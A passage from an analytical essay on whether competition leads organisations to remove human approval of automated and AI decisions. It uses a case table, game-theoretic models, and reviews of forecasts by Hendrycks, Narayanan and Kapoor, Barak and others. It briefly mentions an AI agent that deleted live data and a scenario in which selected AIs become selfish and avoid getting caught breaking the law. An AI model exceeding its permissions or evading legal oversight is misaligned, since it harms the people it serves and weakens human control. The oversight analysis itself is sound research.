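| Blocking files and isolating laptops | Seconds can stop an intruder | A little lost work, for the company | Not much | Disappeared |
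| Shutting down a factory or business system | Seconds can stop an intruder | Large losses for the company and its customers | Partly, by detecting intruders sooner | Usually stayed |
| CrowdStrike's updates | Slightly earlier protection | Billions of dollars, mostly for customers | Yes, with staged releases | Automatic checks had replaced it; testing delays returned after the outage |
| Correspondence chess moves | Nothing | A lost game, for the player | Players already have days | Became close to a formality |
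| Code changes at the company that doubled its output | Progress towards an internal target | Faults, for the company and its users | Yes, with more reviewers | Partly disappeared and partly became a formality |
| AI research | A lead that may grow with each new model | Failed work for the company, possibly much worse for everyone | Yes, if a law slows all companies | Mostly disappeared for single actions; stayed for goals and resources |

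The game fits real cases best when the possible harm from a single mistake is very small or very large. People stopped approving stock orders and laptop isolation, where one mistake does little harm, but kept control of nuclear launches and factory shutdowns, where one mistake could ruin the organisation that made it.

Air strikes are the clearest example of approval becoming a formality, and the victims of mistakes there were mostly civilians on the other side. This is what one would expect when x is large but doesn't fall on the people who decide. The laws of war also gave armies a reason to keep the approval step. It may be typical for a rule to preserve that step while nobody with power over it loses much when it fails.

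The fourth column shows that somebody could have made more time for human decisions in most of these cases, but the people who could do it often had little reason to. Stock exchanges earn more from selling faster access than they would from ending the race for speed, and Israel's government wanted more targets. Nuclear powers, by contrast, paid for submarines because they were in danger themselves.

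Eleven cases are not much evidence, and they aren't a random sample. Most are well known because competition was extreme or something went badly wrong. Researchers are less likely to study a bank that has quietly kept a person checking large payments for twenty years. The table may therefore exaggerate how often human approval fails.

### Where the game fits badly

Speed has no advantage in correspondence chess, so the game-theoretic model predicts that people should keep approval whenever they catch any errors. People stopped adding value anyway because the engines became better than they were. This is a change in k, which can push people out even without a speed race.

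In Gaza, the pressure for speed came mostly from leaders who wanted more strikes. That pressure is closer to the benefit b than to s. The game also leaves out jamming, which matters more than reaction time for Ukraine's drones.

Nuclear weapons break two of the game's assumptions. In the original game, a firm would welcome its competitor's expensive errors. But a mistaken nuclear launch would destroy both the rival and the country that made the mistake, so each side has a selfish reason to want a careful human on the other side. This shared interest may help explain why American and Chinese leaders could agree on human control of nuclear launches while they competed over almost everything else.

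The second assumption is that the fast side gains exactly what the slow side loses. A country might gain little from being faster and still face disaster if it were the only slow one. Suppose the fast side gains 1, the slow side loses 5, and errors cost 2:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep approval** | 0 | −5 |
| **Remove approval** | −1 | −2 |

Now each side does best by copying the other. Both can keep approval indefinitely, but either may remove it if it fears the other will. If a side thinks its rival will remove approval with probability p, removing it first looks better when 5p + (1 − p) > 2, or p > 1/4. This fits Lohn's point that organisations may delegate decisions because they expect an adversary to do so. Submarines help by reducing the loss from being slow.

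The distinction matters for agreements such as the proposals to pace AI development, though the companies may not know which game they are in. If they are in the original game with s > e, each has a reason to break the agreement as soon as it can do so unnoticed. If they are in this second game, none wants to go first, and reassurance may be enough to keep the agreement in place.

Firms may also not know the cost of an error until one happens. CrowdStrike had sent out many updates without a disaster, and Knight Capital had run its router for years, so both could easily have underestimated that cost.

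### Forecasts that the human role will end

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to shape AI systems roughly as natural selection shapes animals. Companies use different AIs, copy the ones that perform best and drop the others. People check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction they stop, "in the name of efficiency". They then give the AI vaguer goals and more power, such as access to bank accounts, and companies that refuse to do this lose to those that do. The surviving AIs would tend to be selfish, because an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Hendrycks presents this as a fictional story that is far from certain, though more realistic than a hopeful alternative.

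The forecast that competition will remove human approval fits stock trading well, because firms compete in so many small contests that slow ones soon lose out. It doesn't fit nuclear launch, since there are only a few nuclear powers and no long series of wars in which the careful ones lose. Competition also tends to eliminate careless firms when they bear the losses themselves, as Knight Capital did. The forecast is strongest where carelessness harms outsiders, because competition doesn't penalize firms for that harm.

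A clean record is also a weaker reason to stop checking than it seems. After 1,000 decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company whose errors cost $100 each would lose up to about 30 cents per decision and can reasonably stop checking, but if each error cost $1 million, it would lose up to about $3,000 per decision, which would pay for a lot of review. Firms that understood this would keep checking the dangerous decisions long after they had stopped checking the others, though it is less clear that they would do so in practice, given how Knight Capital and CrowdStrike behaved.

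*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies with strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps too far to compete. But its main concern is the broader effect on society. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and buy things. If AI does the work, that need fades, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. People could try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

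This adds to the table the possibility that the rules that preserve time for human approval could themselves weaken. The exchanges' resistance to slower trading is a small example of companies defending a race they profit from. Rules have also tightened, as when American regulators imposed automatic limits on brokers after the flash crash. None of the cases is nearly large enough to test a claim about whole societies.

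*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. That assumption may not hold, because a society that stopped working well for people might also have trouble building the power stations and chip factories that AI needs, at least until machines could do all of that work.

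The economic incentive to remove human approval could be very large. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates two economies, one where AI only assists people and one where AI agents can replace them and copy themselves. The economy with agents grew an average of 3.8 percentage points faster each year until 2045, though a few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. The median gap was 2.6 points, which would make the economy with agents about 1.7 times as large as the other after 20 years if it stayed constant.

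Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and calls the two scenarios boundaries, not predictions. The scenarios also differ in much more than an approval step. A country could let agents do most of the work and still require a person to approve large payments or military strikes, which would lower its growth by far less than 3.8 points.

### Forecasts that people will stay in control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of a lasting human role. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they largely accept Branwen's claim about approval. They write that if a person must approve every action, usually either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses to a less safe one. They expect human control to last in other forms, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what an AI can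 access, and designs that make its actions reversible. They also predict that controlling AI will become a larger part of people's jobs.

The two camps therefore disagree less about the approval step than about what human control remains without it. The table gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since people in trading and missile defence moved to making broader decisions in advance. But those broader controls can fail too, as Knight Capital's did.

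Narayanan and Kapoor think that market forces will do most to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They accept that companies have often raced to cut safety, as in garment factories, meatpacking and mining, but argue that these races ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm. Making companies pay is the same as raising L in the game. They also point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has done well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. These are only a handful of companies, but regulators could punish them and the public could see which had crashed.

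Kapoor and Narayanan give social media as a counterexample to their own argument. It is hard to prove which social media product caused which harm, and competition pushed companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves out military AI, which accounts for several of the table's most worrying rows. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt new technology. Defenders therefore can't count on slow adoption to give them time.

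In a conference talk published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling high-stakes tasks. One reason is that reliability has improved much more slowly than ability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which would make it easy to use safely, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. He also divides software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, and expects AI to speed up mainly the writing.

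The nuclear and factory rows fit Narayanan's rule about high stakes. The company that doubled its output is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it cut human review, which is part of delivery. His rule is also explicitly temporary, so it supports a human role while agents remain unreliable, but not necessarily afterwards.

Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, questions whether greater intelligence has to come with independence. In Windows on Theory's *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than the strongest weightlifter. Developers spent most of the computing power behind the GPT models on training them to continue a text, not to pursue goals, so a person can supply the goals and use the model's intelligence.

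Barak adds that the driver could also be an AI, so his argument is a weak reason to expect people to stay, though he doesn't offer it as a guarantee. If most of the intelligence is in the forklift, replacing the human driver with a small piece of software is cheap, and any firm that gains from speed can do it. The forklift analogy is better evidence against a single dominant AI, because many drivers can use the same machine. But Barak notes that a world of many competing agents might not be safer, and in the game, competition creates the problem.

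### Liability and trust

Another argument that humans will keep a role is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. Courts can't fine a program, and a company that has to pay for its agent's errors has a reason to supervise it. Narayanan mentions firms that rushed to automate and then discovered the legal risk when an agent deleted live data.

Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to its causes. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the purchasing agent's bad orders had several causes, including the seller's page, the model, the permissions and the infrequent reviews. Without detailed records of what the agent read and did, a court would struggle to divide the blame. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, add that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a chain of work. By the time anyone notices, the original error may be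 hard to find.

In the table, liability looks strongest for brokers and security companies, whose failures were public and had obvious victims, and weakest in war. Crootof and colleagues show that liability rules sometimes encourage organisations to keep a person in the loop and sometimes discourage it. Even when a rule encourages it, the cheapest way to comply may be to employ someone who signs everything and takes the blame, as Boeing at first blamed the pilots.

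Trust keeps people in their roles more reliably when the person is part of what the customer wants, as with a trader whom clients know or a chess champion. Customers care less about who sends an order to a stock exchange or approves a routine software update.
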